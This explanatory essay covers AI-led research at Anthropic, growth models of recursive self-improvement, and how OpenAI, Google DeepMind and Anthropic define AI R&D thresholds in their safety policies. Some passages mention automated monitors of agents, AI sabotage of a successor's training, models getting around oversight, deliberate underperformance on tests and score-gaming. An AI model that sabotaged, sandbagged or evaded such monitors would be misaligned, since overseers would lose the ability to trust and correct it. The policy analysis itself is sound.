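In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Level 5 would require Claude to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

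At level 4, a person may still choose the problem, redirect the agent halfway through and reject what it produces. The AI would count as having led the task for the researcher who asked only whether the order of training documents matters and got back a finished comparison. It would also count as having led a routine repair that an engineer requested. The 26 per cent figure is therefore compatible with people making every important decision about the next model.

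Supervision can also be thin. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, far too many for people to follow closely. Automatic monitors check each action before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

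AI did most of the rating as well. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Using two models doesn't remove any tendency they share to overrate Claude's part. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

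Human raters would face difficulties too, because they could draw the line between collaborating and leading in different places. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale "quite subjective". Suppose a judge says that AI leads once it does 80 per cent of a task from a single request. If AI went from doing 75 per cent of many tasks to 85 per cent, all of them would cross the line together, and the index would jump even though the work had changed only modestly. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months could be partly due to this effect, so although Claude's share of the work almost certainly grew, it probably didn't grow twenty-six-fold.

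The index also treats AI research as a list of tasks that people do now. Epoch AI warns that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and that some tasks might disappear. For example, agents with another way of sharing results wouldn't need to write summary memos for one another. The list also doesn't identify which tasks matter most. Claude could lead nearly all of the small tasks while people still made the few decisions that shape a model, or it could take over one of those decisions and the index would hardly change.

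Anthropic wants other developers to publish the same measurements. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company believes these developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation. To let outside evaluators monitor such figures, Anthropic also plans to give them the kind of access its internal risk teams have.

METR published a first outside assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. As thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR could publish these main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted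 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to judge who did the work. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends that developers compare their models by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token in text it hasn't seen. On the company's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability that a model gives to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Regular figures of this kind could show whether progress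 in pretraining is speeding up, but not whether AI is responsible, because a larger computer also lowers perplexity.

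## When improvement would sustain itself

AI could cause most of an acceleration without setting off a runaway. A company that hands its research to AI might double its pace once, then hold that pace or slow down again as good ideas become harder to find. In a runaway, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. I. J. Good assumed this would happen once machines could design machines, and economists have since stated the condition explicitly.

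### The growth model

The usual model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure software efficiency, *A*, by how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level, so *A* doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. For models as good as GPT-2 at predicting text, they estimate that *A* has grown 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year.

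The model is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

Here *R* is research input and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures the returns to research. If it is 0.5, four times as much research only doubles the growth rate, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is also 0.5, then once the software is four times as efficient, the same amount of research produces half the growth rate.

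If *R* stays fixed and *β* is above zero, growth slows. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily. AI might avoid this slowdown, because more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case, AI supplies all the research input and *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), so growth speeds up only if *λ* exceeds *β*. If *β* is larger, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

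The illustrative figures below assume the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling takes about 93 per cent (2^−0.1) as long as the last when *λ* − *β* is 0.1, and about 107 per cent as long when it is −0.1.

| Doubling of *A* | *λ* − *β* = 0.1 | *λ* − *β* = 0 | *λ* − *β* = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 months | 12 months | 12.9 months |
| 11th | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
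| 21st | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |

When *λ* − *β* is 0.1, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about fifteen years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case, where capabilities go to infinity in finite time, though no real system does this. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker condition, where growth keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips.

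Yudkowsky compared the start of a runaway to a reactor crossing its critical point. In this model, crossing that point by a little makes almost no difference at first. The second doubling takes 11.2 months just above the point and 12.9 months just below it. Measurements of AI progress are much too rough to detect that difference, so a company could be several years into a runaway before it could tell from its own figures.

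A loop can change a great deal before it fizzles out. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.6, and automation suddenly gives a company ten times its old research input. Progress becomes about 3.2 times faster. It then slows with every doubling of software efficiency, but returns to its old pace only when the software is 100,000 times more efficient than at the jump. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, describes a more detailed calculation with a feedback strength of 0.7. A runaway requires more than 1, but full automation in that calculation still produced 3.5 years of progress in its first year, without any extra compute.

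### People, chips and data

In the simple case, AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, we can write *R* = *H*^(1 − *s*) · *A*^*s*, where *H* is a fixed human contribution and *s* is the weight of AI's contribution. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*sλ* − *β*). When *s* is a half, a runaway requires *λ* to be more than twice *β*, so a company that automates half of its research may still be far from a runaway.

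Even this formula is optimistic, because it assumes that extra AI work can make up for scarce human work, which may not be true of some jobs. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. AI may not be able to do this until some time after it has taken over all of a programmer's typing. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Once the robot has picked all the fruit it can reach, adding more robots of the same height doesn't help, but adding a taller one does.

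Experiments also need chips. Greenblatt's rule of thumb gives research labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. If we split *R* the same way, and AI supplies all the labour while the number of chips stays fixed, *R* rises only in proportion to *A*^0.55. A runaway then requires *λ* to be more than 1.8 times *β*.

The best reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If each experiment needs half the compute, a cluster can run twice as many. Labour and experiments then both rise in step with *A*, and the condition goes back to *λ* > *β*. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, has made the best-known case for a runaway driven by software alone. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he thinks only a few dozen top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers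 at that level. By his estimate, capabilities could improve a thousandfold in a year. That many AI researchers could also spend much longer planning each experiment and stop unpromising ones early.

This reply fails if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A company would then use its more efficient software to run bigger experiments rather than more of them. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had already tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental compute, but their findings were inconclusive. I think the argument over compute mostly depends on whether bigger models need bigger experiments, which is still unclear.

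A shortage of chips could also limit the gains from better algorithms after they are discovered. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has mainly helped large models. They give an extreme version of this pattern in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing without more chips.

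Data could be another limit. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers can probably gain from better filtering of internet text only once, but AI might keep producing new tasks for reinforcement learning.

The length of training runs could also limit the pace of improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an argument by the economist Phil Trammell that limits on doing work in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. In the table's runaway case, the twenty-first doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run now. To go faster, a company would have to fit several doublings into one run, shorten its runs or improve the software around the model.

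AI may also speed up only the kinds of improvement that are easy to check. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a stage that uses half of a training run's compute, *A* can at most double before progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, and it can meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while before it stops doing so. Claude's 52-fold speed-up of a small training program and AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication are evidence that AI can make improvements that are easy to check.

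Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build even better models. This loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if AI did no research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than the research loop and leave it out of their main calculation.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his eight co-authors then tried to estimate whether AI already meets the condition. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

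(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability)

The return to research is *λ*/*β*, which they estimate from past growth. If research effort and efficiency both triple every year, the growth rate of *A* is constant. The extra research must then exactly offset the greater difficulty of finding ideas, so *λ* and *β* must be equal. They take effort and efficiency to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1.

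They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. When compute rises by a factor of about 2.7, the score rises by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect. The last quantity is therefore about 6.5, so the middle one has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. For improvement to sustain itself, each extra point on the index has to make research at least about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

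Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI gave engineers any uplift. If the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported is right, each point added about 9 per cent on average, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. For each point to add 15 per cent, the uplift would have had to be about ninefold. An average over 16 points would hide any recent rise, however. The paper concludes that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

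Changing one input can reverse the result. One of the existing estimates listed in the paper is that efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole training process. If we use that estimate and change nothing else, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would already exceed it. Other corrections make a runaway less likely. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very probably too high. Research effort may also be growing much faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than they assume but progress isn't, the return to research is lower.

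Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham's figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Assuming a different uplift removes much of that gap. With a twofold uplift, and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to allow for research that also depends on compute, Cunningham's method implies that the loop would have to be about 6.5 times stronger.

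Naam supports his view with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human intervention 86 per cent of the time. Naam estimates that they succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. July's results were close to the average for the first seven months of 2026. On METR's test tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had the same 80 per cent success rate at about three hours. Naam grants that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Researchers may also step in when the agent would have managed alone, and staff may give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some improvement. But the figures show that a long chain of unsupervised research tasks was still unlikely to succeed.

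Naam's and Cunningham's estimates are for the loop in 2026, and neither shows that it will stay weak. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 survey by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that it matters much in practice whether the loop stays weak, because AI is improving so quickly anyway.

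### What the "self" refers to

The growth model requires only that *R* rise with *A*, so it works the same way whether a program rewrites itself or a company's models help train their successors. But many arguments about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are about who or what is improving.

The jurist Jonathan Zittrain, in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), compares recursive self-improvement to a family line, in which an AI creates a better child and the child is asked to do the same. In this comparison, no single system improves itself. Roman Yampolskiy, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), suggested avoiding the philosophical problem by reading the abbreviation RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement". What mattered to him was that the system "gets better at getting better".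 By contrast, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement depends on a system's ability to refer to itself.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because developers use old models to write code for new ones. *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, calls this weak recursion and compares it to smiths using iron tools to make more iron. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor, which the essay says has never happened. The distinction is useful, but weak recursion isn't necessarily slow, and according to the essay it could bring the fastest gains in capability so far.

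Several classifications are meant to replace the yes-or-no question. "The Last AI Built by Humans", a preprint published by 35 researchers in China in September 2026, ranks systems on five levels. At the lowest level, a system carries out improvements people have chosen. Further up, it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At the fifth level, it improves the process of improvement itself, which is close to Yampolskiy's definition.

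The lower levels are much less demanding. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for robots, places its system on the first three levels but does not claim the fifth. Systems like this can get halfway up the scale without training a better model, because they can keep the model fixed and improve only the material around it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that early results show progress towards the highest of five proposed levels of AI self-improvement. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, which retells a Live Science report, one system slightly improved a 30-billion-parameter model's benchmark results over four rounds. Bentley objected that programs have improved through feedback for decades, for example in evolutionary computation, where a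 program varies and selects solutions. It is far harder to build an AI that conducts research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

He is right that we can infer little about a thousand gains from four small ones. But most of those older programs improved a design or a strategy in a game. A better coding agent can help with the next round of research, whereas a better design for an aerial can't. The preprint itself acknowledges that the approach needs a lot of compute and human supervision, and that an AI may raise its scores by exploiting flaws in the tests. Kayla Blomqvist, a researcher at Oxford, sees no practical roadmap in the paper but thinks it may help people assess the risks.

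The taxonomy that Sarma and colleagues published with RAND in October 2026 categorizes activity relevant to self-improvement as part of an analysis of policy options. Knowing what AI does inside a company helps policymakers even if nobody can agree on whether the whole company counts as a self-improving system. But Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Without those figures, outsiders can't reliably place a company in any classification.

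Eryk Salvaggio, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that a loop without people could keep improving. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he argues that many agents with the same training are too alike to supply the variety that improvement needs. He compares such a loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound turns to noise. He attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on answers that a computer can check, and sees no reason to assume that other necessary abilities will follow. The two rejected research papers support him, since the agents behind them kept to a narrow set of ideas after their first ones had failed.

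One answer is that the self-improvement loop can take in outside input. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement can run through AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers together. Experiments also add new information. When an agent trains a small model and measures its performance, the result doesn't depend on what the agent believed beforehand, so a bad idea can fail. Developers can also add variety by using different models or by keeping unpromising versions for later, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its archive. Salvaggio himself says that supplying diverse input is not impossible. These answers are weaker if the measurements are unreliable.

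Someone also has to define "better". Zittrain suggests that each AI in the line might refine the definition it inherited, so later generations could be very different from the first. Chen and colleagues found that people still audited the results in nearly all the work they surveyed. They consider a closed loop that rewrites its own standard of success the most consequential case. Such a loop could show steady improvement by its own standard while its models became worse at what people wanted from them.

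## How developers' safety policies define the threshold

In their frontier safety policies, several developers have named a point at which they promise to act, although nobody knows exactly how strong the loop has to be before improvement sustains itself. These policies list the dangerous abilities a company's models might acquire and the precautions the company will take if they do. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The policies are voluntary, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

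The safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all include an AI research threshold, a level of research automation or acceleration at which the policy requires further action. The companies have defined this threshold by the tasks a model can do, the human labour it replaces or adds to, and the speed of progress.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, includes AI research under "model autonomy", together with a model's ability to escape the company's control and survive on its own. It has no separate category for self-improvement. It rates risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical.

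A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a company's working codebase, and those tasks would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example is a pull request that trains a new model on highly diverse data to make it better at editing code. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to do this would speed up research immediately but would not have shown that it could keep producing improvements.

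A model reaches Critical if it can do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a change that doubles compute efficiency. If software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a doubling equals about nine months of ordinary progress. OpenAI says it set this level because fully autonomous research could set off an intelligence explosion, and a burst of new capabilities "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them".

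The framework distinguishes the risk a model poses before precautions from the risk that remains after them. If a model reached High, OpenAI would tighten security and hold back its release until precautions had reduced the remaining risk to Medium. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would stop developing it until the remaining risk was down to High, though work to make it safer could continue.

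OpenAI called these levels speculative. At the time, GPT-4 had been out for nine months, and coding agents were not yet in wide use. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had published the framework well before its models approached such capabilities, so that it could plan what to do when they did.

OpenAI first revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives AI self-improvement its own category. OpenAI reasoned that a rapid acceleration, which would be hard to track and have unpredictable consequences, is a different danger from a model that copies itself and needs different tests. The company also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its practical work.

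The new High level is defined by a model's effect on researchers instead of by a task. A model reaches it when that effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI doesn't convert this into a numerical uplift. If a good assistant raised a researcher's output by half, the High level would mean an uplift of 1.5, and if it doubled the output, an uplift of 2. Fixing the baseline at 2024 keeps the standard from rising as people get used to working with AI.

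There are two ways to reach the new Critical level:

- **A leading indicator**, meant to give advance notice: an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist.
- **A lagging indicator**, which shows what has already happened: the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

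OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

OpenAI's framework lists stronger security as the specific precaution for High self-improvement. OpenAI explains that research may be starting to accelerate at this level, so by then it needs to have made significant progress on the larger safety investments that Critical will require. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it had not yet specified any, and it expected to revise the framework before a model reached Critical.

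OpenAI said at the time that its models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. But it believed it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science". It was also releasing models more often, so it wanted faster tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, had a time horizon of about an hour.

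A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, and the company was still applying it in August 2026.

### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind published the first version of its policy on 17 May 2024. The areas it covered included machine-learning research, alongside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policies. The policy defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk if the company took no precautions. A second version followed in February 2025.

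The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Google gives no figure for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

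"Any team" is ambiguous. It probably means that the model could replace every team, but it could also mean that only one team has to be fully automated, and a company might reach that point much earlier.

Google DeepMind recommends different security for each level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For acceleration it recommends security level 3, which may include measures to stop any one person from accessing a model's parameters on their own. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who stole only the parameters would gain less. For automation it recommends security level 4, with further isolation of the parameters and better-protected data centres, because a thief with enough computing power could otherwise quickly develop far more capable models. The company stresses that the whole field would have to adopt level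 4.

Google can continue developing a model after it reaches either level, but the company has to approve a safety case before releasing the model or using it internally on a large scale. A safety case is a reasoned argument that precautions have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the third version aims to cover more areas of risk and refine how the company assesses them. The policy treats faster research as a danger because models that accelerate it may be better able to undermine human control, companies may have more reason to deploy them in risky ways, and outsiders could misuse them to build other powerful AI. By the time this version was published, AlphaEvolve had cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, and AI was writing about half of Google's new code.

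Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) keeps both definitions. It combines machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) into one area of risk, and adds a lower level for models that might be able to get around basic human oversight. The company introduced lower levels like this one to capture risks that are significant but not yet severe. The new version also requires approval for "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating machine-learning research, instead of large-scale ones. In April 2026, AI was writing 75 per cent of Google's new code.

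### Anthropic's changing definition

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 19 September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. Its nearest equivalent was autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. The company tested this kind of autonomy with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Claude was still a chat assistant at the time, and Claude Opus 3, released six months later, had a time horizon of only about four minutes.

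The policy grouped precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level.

The 15 October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added a threshold for AI research. It covered the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning growth in compute and algorithms combined. Anthropic gives two reasons in the changelog to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). AI that sped up its own development could outpace the company's ability to assess new risks, and it could be an early sign that AI would soon automate research in other fields. The company also made replication only a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability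 it had first chosen required stronger safeguards. At the time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold into two levels to clarify which abilities required precautions beyond ASL-3, its strongest set at the time. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered automating entry-level research, and the higher level covered dramatic acceleration. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written case that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explained how the company had reduced them.

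That May, Anthropic revised its policy, keeping both definitions but excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by the AI itself inside the company, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about twelve hours. Anthropic (2026) judged that the model had not reached AI R&D-4, but said confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new threshold concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

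Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition, not how to measure research. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest precautions would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the change ended the company's pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

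On 2 April 2026, Anthropic revised the new threshold after readers pointed out that a doubling could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. The company said it meant the speed at which models improve, and described the change as mostly a clarification. In a survey a few weeks earlier, its research staff had reported a median fourfold productivity uplift with Claude Mythos Preview, which would have been enough if the threshold had referred to researchers' productivity.

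### The July 2026 version

Anthropic revised the definition again on 8 July 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), summarises it as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's automation of research must plausibly be the cause. Cotra describes these conditions correctly, but meeting them is only one of two ways to meet the threshold.

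Anthropic also considers the threshold met if its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If the company spent $1 billion a year on these employees, their AI replacements could presumably cost up to $5 billion a year.

The acceleration test is also stricter than Cotra's short version. The pace has to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. It also has to be double the rate that Anthropic would now expect without AI's contribution.

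Suppose the fastest earlier rate of progress was 10 points a year on some index of capability. If growth in chips slows, progress without AI's help might fall to 5 points a year, and AI might bring it back up to 10. AI has then doubled the pace, but models are improving no faster than before, so the test is not met. If a surge in chips instead raises the pace without AI to 15 and AI raises it to 20, progress is twice as fast as before but only a third faster than it would be without AI, so the test is still not met. Passing would then take 30 points a year.

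Anthropic said people had asked about something like the first case. It argued that if AI's help only offset a slowdown elsewhere, there could be good reason to expect the overall pace to stay the same. The company wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that this had proved hard to define. So the policy describes a doubling that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if the trend continues.

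Doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithmic progress to more than double if compute keeps growing at its usual pace. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Gains multiply, so fitting two such years into one means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress.

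Cotra makes a similar calculation but also accounts for the compute that experiments need. She estimates that researchers' labour would have to become roughly four to nine times as productive to double the overall rate of progress. This is higher than the 3.5 times from Greenblatt's rule, partly because she assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so the whole acceleration has to come from better algorithms.

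By the time of this revision, Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code.

If its models cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development comprehensively, use AI to search the logs for problems, check its models' behaviour systematically, and pursue ambitious security projects. It must get an outside review of its risk report if the public version leaves out important information. It has to delay development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and Anthropic has to catch up with their precautions. The company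 says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it.

A separate threshold in the same policy, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A company could reach this threshold long before AI doubled the pace of research.

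### The definitions side by side

| Policy and date | What it measures | Level | Main action required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023, High | Task ability | Open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Tighter security; no release until the remaining risk is Medium |
| OpenAI, December 2023, Critical | Task ability | Fully autonomous AI research, such as finding a twofold gain in efficiency | No further development until the remaining risk is High |
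| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Added labour | Equivalent to a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Task ability or speed | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026, acceleration | Speed | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 security; an approved safety case for release and some internal uses |
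| Google DeepMind, September 2025 and April 2026, automation | Replaced labour | Any team that improves AI, at similar cost | Level 4 security, if the field adopts it; the same kind of safety case |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Task ability | Autonomous replication; no threshold for AI research | Stronger safeguards, or a pause |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and March 2025, lower level | Replaced labour | All entry-level research work | ASL-3 security; from March 2025, a case on misalignment |
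| Anthropic, October 2024 and March 2025, higher level | Speed | Dramatic acceleration of effective scaling | From March 2025, safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, February and April 2026 | Speed | Two years of progress in one | Risk reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaced labour or speed | All research scientists and engineers, or a doubled pace plausibly due to AI | As in April, with the planned precautions above |

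None of these definitions uses the share of code written by AI. OpenAI's 2023 definition, which involved a pull request, comes closest, but it depended on whether a model could make one particular, difficult change. An AI could write every line of a company's code without crossing any of the 2026 thresholds, as long as people still did enough of the other work and progress didn't speed up much.

All three companies also make some precautions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would have to announce the change publicly and remain more careful than the other developer. Google DeepMind says some precautions have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Crossing the same threshold can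 therefore lead to different actions depending on who else has crossed it.

### What each measure can catch

A task test can give the earliest warning because a developer can run it before anyone has used the model for research, even on an unfinished model. The developer can also repeat the test on the next model and let outsiders run it. But models outgrow fixed tests. The tasks in Anthropic's first policy took an expert two to eight hours, and by early 2026 Claude's time horizon was longer than that. Once a model passes every task, the developer can no longer use the test to show that the model is safely below the threshold.

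In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from fixed tests and began to require a positive argument that a model was well below the threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

Tests can also underestimate a model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound, and it studies whether a model might deliberately perform worse when tested.

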